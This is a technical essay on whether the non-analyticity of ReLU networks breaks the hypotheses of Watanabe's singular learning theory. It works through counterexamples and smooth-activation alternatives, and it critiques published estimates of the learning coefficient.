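# Does the non-analyticity of ReLU networks undermine singular learning theory?

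## What Watanabe's theorems assume, and how ReLU breaks the assumption

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed from the late 1990s on, is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how Bayesian learning behaves when many parameter settings give the same model. Neural networks are the standard example. Swapping two hidden units, or scaling up the weights into a unit and scaling down the weights out of it, does not change what the network computes. Classical statistics does not cover such models because it assumes a single best parameter with a bowl-shaped error surface around it.

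Watanabe's main theorems assume that the log-likelihood is an analytic function of the parameters. A function is analytic if it equals a convergent power series near every point of its domain, which is a stronger condition than being infinitely differentiable. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, max(0, x), which has a corner at zero. Such a network is not analytic in its weights, so the theorems do not apply to it as stated. How much this matters depends on how the proofs use analyticity.

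### A network as a statistical model

Take inputs x from a density q(x), and let r(x, w) be the output of a network whose weights form a vector w of d numbers. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, treat such a network as a regression model: the label y equals r(x, w) plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Suppose the data really come from a network with weights w₀, and write Δ(x, w) = r(x, w) − r(x, w₀) for the difference in output. For a data point with noise ε, the log-likelihood ratio (the logarithm of the true density over the model's density) works out to

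f = ½Δ² − εΔ.

Averaging over the noise and the inputs removes the second term. What remains is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model:

K(w) = ½ ∫ Δ(x, w)² q(x) dx.

K is never negative, and it is zero exactly on the true parameter set, the weights for which the network computes the true function. In a regular model this set is one point, and K is approximately a quadratic bowl near it. In a network the set is typically a curve or a higher-dimensional surface, often with crossings and cusps. For ReLU networks, Murfet and colleagues showed that the matrix of second derivatives of K is degenerate at every nontrivial true parameter, because of the rescaling symmetry just described. The usual Laplace approximation is therefore invalid, as is any other approximation that divides by the determinant of this matrix.

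### The two theorems and the exponent λ

The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the density of n data points after averaging over the prior φ(w). Bayesian model comparison prefers the model with the lower free energy. Watanabe, in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, gave an early proof that, on average,

Fₙ = nS + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

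Here S is the entropy of the data, λ is a positive rational number called the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called its multiplicity. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the textbook penalty of ½ log n per parameter.

The other main result is that if one predicts by averaging the model over the posterior, the expected divergence from the truth (the generalization error) is λ/n to leading order. This is consistent with the first result, because the expected generalization error equals the expected increase in free energy from one more data point, minus S, and λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n.

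The singular theory's prediction can differ greatly from the regular formula's. In *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2018), Watanabe fitted a product of two 6-by-6 matrices to 500 data points whose true matrix had rank 3. With 72 parameters, the regular formula predicts an error of 36/500, or 0.072. The singular theory predicts 0.034, and the average over 25 simulated data sets was 0.035. The model is polynomial in its parameters, so it satisfies the analyticity assumption.

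Geometrically, λ is an exponent for volume. Let V(t) be the prior probability of the weights with K(w) < t. The volume law states that for small t

V(t) ≈ constant × t^λ × (log 1/t)^(m−1).

For a bowl K = |w|² in d dimensions, the region K < t is a ball of radius √t, so its volume is proportional to t^(d/2) and λ = d/2. In two dimensions, λ is 1 for the bowl but 1/4 for K = w₁²w₂⁴, because K is small near both axes, which leaves a much larger volume at low K. If we ignore the randomness of the data, the free energy is minus the logarithm of the integral of exp(−nK(w))φ(w). That integral is roughly V(1/n), the volume of weights with K below 1/n, because the exponential suppresses the rest. The free energy is therefore about −log V(1/n), which is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

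Watanabe also defines λ through the zeta function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw. The function extends to the whole complex plane except for poles, the largest of which is at −λ and has order m. With K = w² on the interval from −1 to 1 and a constant weight of 1, the integral is 2/(2z + 1). The pole is at −1/2, so λ = 1/2, the same value the volume definition gives. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, uses a Mellin transform to convert between the two definitions.

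### The conditions

*Equations of States* assumes that the parameter set W is compact, with a boundary defined by analytic inequalities, and that the prior is a positive smooth function times a nonnegative analytic one. It also assumes that the truth is realizable, meaning that K(w) = 0 for at least one w in W. Certain moments of the log-likelihood ratio f must be finite, and f must be an analytic function of w with values in L^s(q) for some s of at least 6.

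The last condition is that, near every w, f can be written as a power series in w that converges in L^s(q), the space of functions of the data point whose s-th power has a finite average. The coefficients of the series are themselves functions of the data point. The condition applies to f itself, before any averaging. For regression with Gaussian noise, *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (Watanabe, 2018) imposes it directly on the difference Δ between the two outputs, with s at least 8.

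Watanabe has relaxed some of the other conditions, including realizability, which *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) replaces with the inequality E[f] ≥ c·E[f²] near the optimal parameters, for some constant c > 0. That paper still assumes analyticity, as does recent work. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, adopt the free-energy theorem with Watanabe's hypotheses, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists real-analyticity first among them. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) also assumes an analytic loss for its main theorem, and reports that its experiments on ReLU networks "do not clearly support the claim".

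### Where the proof uses analyticity

The proof first discards the region where K exceeds a small constant, because the posterior has almost no mass there. It then uses analyticity in two separate ways near the true parameter set.

One is to measure the volume. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities (1964) guarantees that, for an analytic K, there is a change of coordinates w = g(u) after which K is locally a plain product of even powers,

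K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) ··· ,

while the prior times the Jacobian of g becomes a product |u₁^h₁ · u₂^h₂ ···| times a positive factor. The zeta integral then splits into one-variable integrals of u^(2kz+h), each equal to 1/(2kz + h + 1) on the interval from 0 to 1. Each has a pole at −(h + 1)/(2k). The learning coefficient is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) over all coordinates and all the local patches.

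Watanabe works through an example from a small network with three parameters, where K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. On one patch, the substitution keeps a and b and replaces c with a new coordinate v, where c = ab(bv − 1). Then ab + c = ab²v, so K = a²b⁴(v² + 1). The factor v² + 1 is never zero, so it does not affect λ. The Jacobian is |ab²|. The candidate values for λ are therefore (1 + 1)/2 = 1 from a and (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 from b. No other patch gives a smaller value, so λ = 3/4, half of the regular value 3/2.

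The other job is to control the noise. A learner never sees K, only the average Kₙ of f over the n data points. Watanabe writes

Kₙ(w) = K(w) − √(K(w)/n) · ξₙ(w),

where ξₙ is the sum of (K − f)/√K over the data points, divided by √n. Away from the true parameter set, ξₙ is a sum of independent terms with mean zero, and the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian for large n. On the true parameter set it reads 0/0. That is the very place where the posterior concentrates, so the proof cannot leave it undefined.

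Resolution puts only K in normal form, so the proof must also show that f is divisible by √K, that is, f = a(x, u)·u^k, where u^k is short for u₁^k₁ · u₂^k₂ ··· and a is well-behaved. Watanabe expands f in a power series in u and separates the terms that contain the factor u^k from those that do not. Near the true set, K is comparable to half the average of f², so f²/K has a bounded average. A term without the factor u^k would make this average blow up as u approaches the true set, so there are no such terms. After the division, ξₙ is defined everywhere and converges to a Gaussian process. Later steps of the proof also use bounds on the gradient of ξₙ, which come from the analyticity of a.

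These two jobs are called the volume step and the division step below. They can fail separately. For example, suppose Δ = w·(cos(1/w)·e₁(x) + sin(1/w)·e₂(x)), where e₁ and e₂ are orthogonal functions of unit length. Then K = w²/2 exactly, which is analytic, and the volume law holds with λ = 1/2. But Δ/w keeps rotating as w goes to zero and has no limit, so no continuous quotient exists at the true parameter. Watanabe acknowledges this kind of problem in the discussion at the end of *Equations of States*. If the factorization holds for some non-analytic f, with a suitably behaved a, the theorems follow, but it fails in some examples, and it is not easy to judge which case applies.

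### Why infinite differentiability is not enough

It is natural to hope that "analytic" is a convenience and that "smooth" would do. It would not. Take one parameter w between −1 and 1, and let y be Gaussian with variance 1 and mean √2·exp(−1/(2w²)), the true mean being 0. Then

K(w) = exp(−1/w²), with K(0) = 0.

This function has derivatives of every order, and all of them vanish at w = 0. Its power series there is identically zero although the function is not, so it is not analytic. The region where K(w) < t is |w| < 1/√(log(1/t)), which has length 2/√(log(1/t)). This length shrinks more slowly than any positive power of t and is still about 0.38 at t = 10⁻¹². No positive λ fits, and the free energy grows only like ½ log log n instead of λ log n.

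The division step works here because f/√K equals √K − √2·ε, which is continuous at w = 0. The failure comes entirely from the volume, and it occurs even though the model is smooth.

Watanabe gives an example of the opposite kind to explain why the part of the prior that may vanish has to be analytic too. If the prior near the origin is proportional to exp(−1/‖w‖²) and the origin is the only true parameter, the errors need not be proportional to 1/n. In one dimension with K = w², the integral of exp(−nw² − 1/w²) over the real line is √(π/n)·exp(−2√n), so the penalty in the free energy grows like 2√n and the generalization error falls like 1/√n. Smooth functions can therefore make the penalty far smaller or far larger than the theorem allows.

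### The smallest ReLU counterexample

A ReLU network violates the hypothesis in another way, because ReLU has a corner. Murfet and colleagues give a minimal example whose only parameter is a shift b. The model is ReLU(x − b), the true function is ReLU(x), and x is uniform on the interval from −N to N.

For b between 0 and N, the two functions differ by x when x lies between 0 and b, and by b from there up to N. Squaring and integrating gives b³/3 + b²(N − b). The same sum for negative b gives Nb² + |b|³/3. Up to a constant factor, then,

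K(b) = Nb² − (2/3)b³ for b ≥ 0,

K(b) = Nb² − (1/3)b³ for b ≤ 0.

The value and the first two derivatives of K match at b = 0, but the third derivative is −2 on the left and −4 on the right. K is therefore twice continuously differentiable but not three times, so it is not analytic. The jump comes from the corner of the model passing over the corner of the true function, not from the sharp edges of the uniform distribution. For any continuous input density q, the same calculation gives a jump from −2q(0) to −4q(0), so it also occurs with Gaussian inputs.

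Averaging over inputs makes K smoother than ReLU itself, and sometimes makes it analytic. Suppose the model is c·ReLU(x − b), the true function is zero, and the inputs are Gaussian. Then K = ½c²A(b), where A(b) is the average of ReLU(x − b)² and is an analytic, strictly positive function of b. Hironaka's theorem therefore applies, and λ = 1/2. But an analytic K helps only with the volume step, and the proof also uses Watanabe's condition on the log-likelihood ratio. At a fixed input x, that ratio still has a corner where b = x. As a function of b with values in L^s(q), ReLU(x − b) has a first derivative, the step function that equals −1 for x > b and 0 otherwise. For s ≥ 6 it has no second derivative, and therefore no power series.

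The volume law still holds in the shift example, with λ = 1/2, the regular value for one parameter. For |b| ≤ N, the formulas above place K between Nb²/3 and 4Nb²/3, so the region K < t is an interval whose length is of order √t. According to Watanabe's 2022 review, the volume argument works even when K is not analytic, provided K is an analytic function times a strictly positive one. Here the analytic factor is b² and the positive one is N − (2/3)b or N − (1/3)b. Murfet and colleagues point out that one should not, strictly speaking, talk of the real log canonical threshold of a ReLU network. That is the algebraic geometers' name for λ, and its definition assumes that K is analytic, though the volume exponent can exist even when K is not.

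The division also works, though not in the way the general proof requires. The quotient (ReLU(x − b) − ReLU(x))/b has absolute value at most 1, and as b goes to zero it tends to −1 for positive x and to 0 for negative x. Its distance from that limit in L^s(q) shrinks like |b|^(1/s), which is too slow for a derivative at b = 0, so Watanabe's bounds on the gradient of ξₙ are not available. They are not needed here, because the quotient is a bounded monotone function of x for each b. By standard results on empirical processes, the largest value of the noise term therefore stays bounded in probability as n grows. Since K lies between two multiples of b², the marginal likelihood, relative to the true density of the data, is 1/√n times a factor that stays away from zero and infinity. The free energy thus has the ½ log n penalty that the theorem gives, even though the model violates the theorem's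 hypothesis.

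## The case that the gap matters

The model in the shift example can only move a corner along the input axis. A larger ReLU network can also switch a unit off entirely or combine several corners into a very narrow spike, and both change the mathematics.

### Who regards the gap as real

Watanabe himself thinks the gap matters. In *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023), he and Nagayasu write that the conventional theory "cannot be applied to non-differentiable ReLU neural networks", and they bound the free energy by other means. Newer work on computing λ keeps the same restriction, including *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) and *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026).

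Ege Erdil made a broader objection in the discussion under his forum post *My impression of singular learning theory* (2023). He argues that analytic functions are rigid because their values on one small open set fix their values everywhere. He therefore considers it "more pernicious" to pretend that networks are analytic than that they are smooth. He adds that the usual approximation theorems do not help. The Stone-Weierstrass theorem, for instance, shows that polynomials can uniformly approximate any continuous function on a compact set, but uniform closeness does not determine behavior at a singularity.

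He is right about approximation. For any η > 0, the functions w⁴ and w²(w² + η) differ by at most η on the interval from −1 to 1, but λ is 1/4 for the first and 1/2 for the second. The rigidity part of his objection needs an example in which the conclusions fail without the assumption, because an assumption can be strong without being necessary.

Joar Skalse's well-known critique, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), rests mainly on grounds other than analyticity. Skalse argues that a low λ need not go with a simple function, and illustrates this with a 15-parameter model of fourth-degree polynomials. That model is analytic, so the criticism would stand even if every network were analytic. As a secondary point, he says the claim that the most singular parameters come to dominate the posterior depends heavily on analyticity together with infinite data. He does not find the non-analyticity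 of ReLU necessarily very worrying by itself, since analytic activations can approximate ReLU.

### A unit that is switched off

One hidden unit is enough to produce a value of λ that Watanabe's theorem rules out. The calculation is elementary and does not come from a published paper. Let the model be q·ReLU(wx + b), with inputs x uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and let the true function be zero. Then

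K = ½q² · E[ReLU(wx + b)²].

Whenever b < −|w|, the quantity wx + b is negative for every possible input, so the unit is dead and outputs zero whatever the value of q. K is therefore zero on an open region of the parameter space, but it is positive elsewhere, for example at q = w = b = 1. No analytic function on a connected domain can do this, for the reason Erdil gives.

With a uniform prior on the cube where q, w and b all lie between −1 and 1, the dead region makes up a quarter of the prior. As t goes to zero, the volume V(t) of weights with K < t therefore tends to 1/4 instead of zero, so λ = 0. Watanabe's theorem gives a positive λ for any analytic K that is not identically zero.

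A dead unit gives the data the same probability as the true distribution does, so the marginal likelihood is at least a quarter of the true density for every data set. As n grows, the posterior probability of live units goes to zero, and the penalty in the free energy converges to log 4, about 1.39, instead of growing with log n.

Now replace ReLU by SiLU, the smooth activation x/(1 + exp(−x)), which has a similar shape. SiLU is zero only at x = 0, so the unit computes the zero function only if q = 0 or w = b = 0. Near w = b = 0, SiLU(z) is about z/2, which gives

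K ≈ q²(w²/3 + b²)/8.

The factor q² gives a candidate value of 1/2 for λ, and the other factor gives 1. λ is the smaller of the two, so the penalty is ½ log n. A redundant SiLU unit therefore adds a penalty that keeps growing with the data, while a redundant ReLU unit does not. This is consistent with the construction Nagayasu and Watanabe use for their bound, in which negative weights and biases keep redundant units inactive. For bounded inputs, those units add nothing to the coefficient of log n in the bound.

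The bounded inputs matter here because, with Gaussian inputs, a unit with w ≠ 0 is never completely dead. Some rare input will always activate it. For negative b and small w, that input has to lie beyond |b|/|w|, and K is roughly exp(−b²/(2w²)), up to powers of w and b. An ordinary ReLU unit therefore produces essentially the same flat function that looked contrived in the smooth counterexample discussed earlier. Again, no positive λ fits, and the penalty is at most ½ log log n plus a constant.

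A defender of the theory can accept the calculation for bounded inputs and still argue that it does the theory little damage. The general expansion of the free energy, nS + λ log n, remains correct there with λ = 0. The example refutes the claim that λ must be positive, and it shows that one cannot take λ from an analytic network of similar shape.

### A spike made of three units

The division step can fail too, and more seriously. This calculation is also not from a published paper. Take three hidden units with incoming weight 1 and combine them as

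g(x) = q·[ReLU(x − c + δ) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − δ)].

The graph of g is a triangle centred at c, with height qδ and base 2δ, and g is zero everywhere else. Only the biases depend on c and δ. If q, c and δ stay between −1 and 1, no weight or bias exceeds 2 in absolute value. Let the true function again be zero and the inputs uniform on the interval from −1 to 1. For a triangle that fits inside this interval, with δ > 0, the average of g² is q²δ³/3, so

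K = q²δ³/6.

The volume step works because, for a fixed centre, V(t) follows a power law with λ = 1/3. The division step requires that the log-likelihood ratio f, divided by √K, stay bounded in L^s for some s of at least 6. Since f = ½g² − εg, where ε is the label noise, whether this holds near the true parameter set depends on g divided by its L² norm. The peak of that quotient is √3/√δ, which grows without limit as the triangle narrows. Its L^s norm is proportional to δ^(1/s − 1/2), which is unbounded for every s above 2. For s = 6 the exponent is −1/3, so making the triangle a thousand times narrower makes the norm ten times as large.

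In a SiLU network with the same weights, by contrast, the same combination of three units is approximately qδ² times the second derivative of SiLU for small δ, and dividing by the L² norm leaves a fixed, bounded function. Because their corners are perfectly sharp, ReLU units with bounded weights can make arbitrarily narrow spikes, which analytic units with bounded weights cannot.

The failure also affects the noise term ξₙ. For any finite data set, we can centre the triangle on one data point and shrink δ until no other point lies under it. ξₙ is then approximately ε·√(6/(nδ)), which is unbounded as δ → 0. The proof requires ξₙ to converge uniformly to a Gaussian process with bounded paths, so it does not apply here.

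A consequence of the theory is false for the best-fitting parameter, so the problem is not only with the proof. Watanabe's formula Kₙ = K − √(K/n)·ξₙ implies that no parameter's log-likelihood can exceed the truth's by more than ξₙ²/4. When the division step works on a compact parameter set, the maximum of ξₙ stays bounded in probability, and so does the best fit's log-likelihood advantage over the truth.

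With the triangles, the best-fitting network overfits by an amount that increases with n, whereas the analytic theory predicts a bounded amount. If δ is slightly larger than n^(−1/3), about n^(1/3) triangles fit side by side, up to a logarithmic factor. Each covers different data points, so the noise under one is independent of the noise under the others. Fitting the height of a single triangle gains Z²/2 in log-likelihood, where Z is a standard normal variable, and the largest of n^(1/3) such gains is about (1/3) log n. The required q stays within its bounds because each triangle still covers enough data.

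The λ log n formula for the Bayesian free energy may well still hold for ReLU networks, because the free energy averages over all the weights and the few triangles that happen to fit the noise well occupy little prior volume. But a proof has to control the noise in some other way, since dividing f by √K does not work.

### What happens to a theorem about λ

Results that build on λ inherit the assumption of analyticity. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Atsuyoshi Muta and Masaaki Imaizumi consider the Hessian of the expected loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. The rank of this matrix counts the directions in which the loss curves at second order. They prove that at any local minimum

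rank of the Hessian ≤ 2λ,

where λ is the learning coefficient of a small neighbourhood of that minimum.

The proof changes coordinates so that the loss becomes |u|² plus a nonnegative remainder that depends only on the other coordinates, where u has r components and r is the rank of the Hessian. Adding a nonnegative remainder can only shrink the region of low loss, so λ is at least the value for |u|² alone, which is r/2. The inequality can be strict. One of Muta and Imaizumi's test cases is a product of two matrices with 3 inputs, 10 outputs and a hidden width of 2, where the true matrix has rank 1. At one of the minima they examine, the Hessian has rank 12 but 2λ is 14, because λ also reflects higher-order curvature. They also use the inequality to bound generalization error near a global minimum, so that bound depends on the same assumption.

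Lucius Bushnaq (2024), in *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, cites the inequality as an existing result and adds the upper bound λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4 for a model with d parameters. His argument requires that the loss at a minimum not begin with an odd power in any direction, but the loss of a ReLU network can. In the triangle model, fix q = 1 and the centre c, and let δ take both signs. Then K = |δ|³/6, which is twice continuously differentiable and has zero second derivative at its minimum. The upper bound would give λ ≤ 1/4, but the volume of the region K < t is proportional to t^(1/3), so λ = 1/3.

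The lower bound, λ ≥ r/2, is more robust. If λ is defined as the volume exponent, the bound requires only that the loss have two continuous derivatives. The loss is then strongly convex in r directions near the minimum. For any fixed values of the other coordinates, the condition K < t confines these r coordinates to a region whose diameter is of order √t. The volume is therefore at most a constant times t^(r/2), which gives λ ≥ r/2 without any power series. This argument applies to a ReLU network only if those two derivatives exist.

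Muta and Imaizumi also tested their theorem numerically on ReLU networks and on networks with GELU, another smooth, analytic activation. The networks had three Gaussian inputs, one output and no biases, and the true function was zero. Two architectures had a single hidden layer, of width 5 or 10, and the third had five hidden layers. For each network, they built five parameter points at which it computes the zero function. At the first point, every unit in the last hidden layer has outgoing weight zero. At the other four points, one, two, three and four of those units, respectively, have zero incoming weights instead. They drew the remaining weights at random.

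At each point they computed the eigenvalues of the Hessian from 1,024 inputs and estimated λ using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampler that takes gradient steps with added random noise. They ran the sampler for 2,500 steps from that point and discarded the first 750. The estimate is the average increase in loss over the remaining steps, multiplied by N/log N with N = 1,024. For the GELU networks, twice the estimated λ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. The results for the ReLU networks did not clearly support this bound, and they attribute this to ReLU not being analytic.

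The design makes this result hard to interpret, because at four of the five points the Hessian of the ReLU network does not exist. When a unit's incoming weights are all zero, every input sits exactly on its kink. To see the effect, take two units with a fixed unit vector v and let the output be

a·ReLU(s·v·x) + α·ReLU(v·x), with a ≠ 0,

near s = α = 0. The first unit has zero incoming weights there and the second has zero outgoing weight, as in the experiment. For standard Gaussian inputs the average squared output is

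½(as + α)² for s ≥ 0,

½(a²s² + α²) for s ≤ 0.

The mixed second derivative is a on one side of s = 0 and 0 on the other, so the Hessian does not exist there. The volume exponent still exists and is λ = 1/2, because the loss is zero along the half-line as + α = 0 with s > 0, and the region of low loss around it is a strip of width of order √t. The second derivatives from the right form a matrix of rank 1, which agrees with the inequality, but those from the left form a matrix of rank 2, which exceeds 2λ = 1. The same mismatch between left and right second derivatives occurs in the five-layer network, provided the second unit is active for some inputs.

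PyTorch and JAX still return a matrix at such a point because they set the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. A unit with zero incoming weights then contributes only zeros to the computed Hessian, although the true loss grows quadratically as those weights move away from zero. The eigenvalues therefore reflect this convention rather than the shape of the loss.

The Hessian does exist at the first point. With one hidden layer and randomly drawn incoming weights, the loss near that point is a positive definite quadratic form in the outgoing weights, with coefficients that vary analytically with the incoming weights. The Hessian's rank and 2λ therefore both equal the width, 5 or 10, for both ReLU and GELU. Any violation of the inequality there would have to come from the sampling estimate, not the activation.

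## The reply that smooth activations avoid the problem

Dead units and arbitrarily narrow spikes both depend on ReLU having an exact corner. A common reply is that the corner is unnecessary because smooth activations can replace ReLU. Murfet and colleagues point out that SiLU networks perform competitively on standard benchmarks and conclude that ReLU's non-analyticity is "probably not fundamental". Jesse Hoogland's introductory forum post on the theory, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, also treats it as unimportant.

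Some defenders make the argument more concrete by giving SiLU a sharpness τ:

σ(x) = x/(1 + exp(−τx)).

The usual SiLU has τ = 1, and as τ grows the function tends to ReLU. At a large enough τ, the two are indistinguishable at a computer's numerical precision. The losses are then practically equal, so the posteriors should be too, even though the true parameter sets may be quite different mathematically. The same defenders concede that few precise results describe how the posterior changes with τ.

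A reader who reviewed Hoogland's post disagreed, arguing that GELU is more complicated than ReLU, which probably makes λ harder to compute, and that a sequence of smooth functions converging to ReLU brings complications of its own. Smoothing also destroys ReLU's scaling symmetry, and the theory exploits symmetries. The point about computation has some support. In *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, Aoyagi (2025) extends her analysis of deep linear networks to three-layer networks with ReLU, which is itself linear on each side of its corner.

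The reply conflates two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the networks people now use are analytic, so the theorems apply to them directly. The second is that an analytic network can stand in for a ReLU network, so we can learn about the ReLU network from a theorem about the analytic one.

### Are the networks in use analytic?

The reply is mostly right about activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) uses analyticity for a different purpose, to prove that different prompts almost never produce the same internal state. An appendix lists the activations of 18 language models, including Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. All 18 use SiLU, GELU or a gated version of one of them (SwiGLU or GeGLU), which multiplies the activation's output by a second linear function of the input.

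SiLU is analytic because it is x divided by 1 + exp(−x), which is never zero for real x. GELU is analytic because it is x times the normal distribution function, whose power series converges everywhere. Gating multiplies analytic functions together, so the result is also analytic. Attention and layer normalization are analytic too, because the softmax divides by a positive sum and the normalization adds a small positive constant under its square root.

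For a language model of this kind, Watanabe's condition on the log-likelihood ratio is easy to meet. The vocabulary and context length are finite, so there are finitely many possible inputs. The ratio is therefore a finite list of analytic functions of the weights, and requiring convergence in L^s(q) adds no further restriction. Realizability and the other hypotheses have to be checked separately.

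Some language models, however, use activations that are not analytic. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 models, which are not on the list, use squared ReLU, max(0, x)², whose second derivative jumps at zero. OpenAI's gpt-oss clamps the inputs to its SwiGLU units at a fixed limit, which introduces a corner into a network that the list counts as analytic.

Expert routing is a larger exception. Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3 and several other models on the list are mixtures of experts, in which a router scores a set of subnetworks for each token and runs only the k with the highest scores. When a small change in the weights swaps the experts ranked k and k + 1, one subnetwork replaces the other, and the output jumps unless the two agree. This makes the network discontinuous in its weights, whereas a ReLU network is continuous.

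Between these jumps the model is analytic. If no prompt produces an exact tie at a given true parameter, the routing stays fixed in some neighbourhood of that parameter, and the local theory applies there. But there are so many possible prompts that this neighbourhood may be far smaller than the region the posterior spreads over. So the claim that current models are analytic is fair for dense transformers with SiLU or GELU, but wrong as stated for many of the largest open-weight models.

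### One unit with ReLU and with SiLU

In a small case, we can settle by hand whether a smooth network can stand in for a ReLU network. The calculation is not from a published paper. Let the model be q·σ(wx) with q and w positive and bounded, the true function be σ(x), and the inputs be standard Gaussian.

With ReLU, q·ReLU(wx) = qw·ReLU(x), so

K = ¼(qw − 1)².

This is zero along the whole curve qw = 1. The region K < t is a strip around the curve with width of order √t, so λ = 1/2.

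With SiLU at any finite τ, the model matches the true function at large positive x only if qw = 1, and then at other x only if w = 1. The only true parameter is therefore q = w = 1. The derivatives of the output with respect to q and w are linearly independent there, so K has a nondegenerate minimum in two dimensions and λ = 1. Since this holds for every finite τ, λ does not approach the ReLU value as τ grows.

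The bowl is extremely shallow in one direction, though. Move a little along the old curve, to w = 1 + ε and q = 1/(1 + ε). The SiLU output changes only for inputs within a few multiples of 1/τ of zero, and there it changes by about ε/τ. Squaring this and averaging over a band of width about 1/τ gives a quantity of order ε²/τ³. Working out the integral gives

K ≈ 0.2·ε²/τ³.

This movement becomes detectable only when nK reaches order 1, which requires n to be of order τ³. For smaller n, the SiLU unit has the same free-energy penalty as the ReLU unit, ½ log n. For n much larger than τ³, its penalty is log n − (3/2) log τ, up to a constant. The two expressions are equal at n = τ³.

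The argument from machine precision is right that, for a fixed number n of data points, a sharp enough SiLU network has practically the same posterior as the ReLU network. But Watanabe's theorem describes what happens when n grows and the model stays fixed. The theorem's bounded remainder contains the term −(3/2) log τ, which is bounded for each τ but not over all τ at once. In this example there is no range of n in which the SiLU unit both resembles ReLU and follows its own λ log n formula.

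For the usual SiLU, with τ = 1, the extra direction shows up within a few hundred data points. So for this purpose, a real language model that uses SiLU has its own λ and does not closely approximate a ReLU network.

The required n can grow exponentially with τ rather than as τ³. This happens for the dead unit described earlier, with inputs between −1 and 1, |q| at most 1, and a bias negative enough that the activation's input never rises above −0.1. A SiLU unit with τ = 100 still produces some output, but K is at most about 10⁻¹¹, so detecting that output would take about a hundred billion data points.

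The narrow triangles that let a ReLU network overfit do follow the cubic rule. The useful ones are about n^(−1/3) wide, and SiLU units can copy them as long as that width exceeds 1/τ, or equivalently while n is below τ³. For larger n, the SiLU network cannot form narrower shapes, so its advantage over the truth levels off at about log τ, while the ReLU network's advantage keeps growing.

### The estimates from 2020

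Murfet and colleagues also offered numerical evidence by estimating λ for small ReLU networks and for SiLU networks with τ = 100. Each network had two inputs, drawn uniformly from [−1, 1]², and one hidden layer of H = 5 units, giving 21 parameters including an output constant. The true function was a sum of m units with evenly spaced directions, each with bias −1/3, for m = 3, 4 and 5.

With n = 1,000 data points, they sampled from tempered posteriors, in which the likelihood is raised to a power β, at five values of β. The theory predicts that the average total loss rises linearly with 1/β, with slope λ. They fitted that slope:

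| Units in the true function | ReLU estimate of λ | SiLU estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.526 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.539 |
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.556 |

The points lay close to a straight line in every case, and the two activations gave nearly identical slopes. The researchers argued from this that the theory's predictions carry over to ReLU networks in practice.

An experiment of this size cannot distinguish the two activations, so agreement was to be expected whether or not the theory covers ReLU. At τ = 100 the activations never differ by more than 0.003, while the label noise has standard deviation 1. The value of τ³ is a million, a thousand times the number of data points. Tempering makes that ratio larger, because with values of β centred on about 0.1, the 1,000 points counted as about 100. In the one-unit example at n = 1,000, doubling w and halving q would change nK by about 0.00003.

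The estimates also look wrong. For m = 5, the true function needs all five hidden units, and each can be rescaled without changing the output, so the true parameter set has dimension 5. Murfet and colleagues note that λ would be 8 if K were quadratic in the remaining 16 directions, and they take the estimate of 0.555 as evidence that it is not.

But a direct check shows that it is. To first order, changing a hidden unit's weights and bias adds a linear function of the inputs, with three free coefficients, on the side of the boundary line where the unit is active. The five lines are distinct and all cross the square, so the resulting 15 functions are linearly independent of each other and of the output constant. K therefore has positive curvature in 16 directions, and λ = 8. The SiLU network lacks the rescaling symmetry, all 21 directions have positive curvature, and λ = 10.5. The true values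 differ by 2.5, or ½ per unit, as in the one-unit example. The experiment gave about 0.56 for both.

A likely explanation is that the sampler was measuring a much simpler model. If all five hidden units were switched off and only the output constant were fitted, the slope would be near 1/2. The prior gave every weight a standard deviation of 50, so the particular combinations of weights that reproduce the true function have very low prior probability. At an effective sample size of 100, their better fit does not make up for this. Dead units are much more probable under the prior, and at τ = 100 a dead SiLU unit is as good as a dead ReLU unit. This would explain both the low values and the agreement between the columns.

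Later estimates have not settled the matter. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* compares GELU and ReLU networks, but the comparison does not help because the Hessian does not exist at most of its ReLU points. In the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet describes tests of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampler that needs less compute, on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. The estimates were fairly close to the true λ, which is known for these networks. However, deep linear networks have no activation function, and Murfet warns that they are less degenerate than real networks in important ways.

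Murfet says that the absolute values of λ estimated for language models are most likely not correct, and that he trusts changes in the estimate during training more than its level. Such estimates can be useful for finding when a network reorganizes itself, but we cannot use them to tell whether a ReLU network and a smooth one have the same λ, because that depends on the absolute values.

### Analytic networks far from the limit

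Dmitry Vaintrob's objection to the theory would remain even if every network were analytic. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, he argues that the limit of infinite data, in which λ is defined, is irrelevant at any realistic data size. His example is a network with one input, 128 hidden tanh units and no biases,

f(x) = Σ vᵢ·tanh(wᵢx),

which has 256 parameters. The true function is zero and the inputs are Gaussian. Tanh is analytic, so Watanabe's theory applies.

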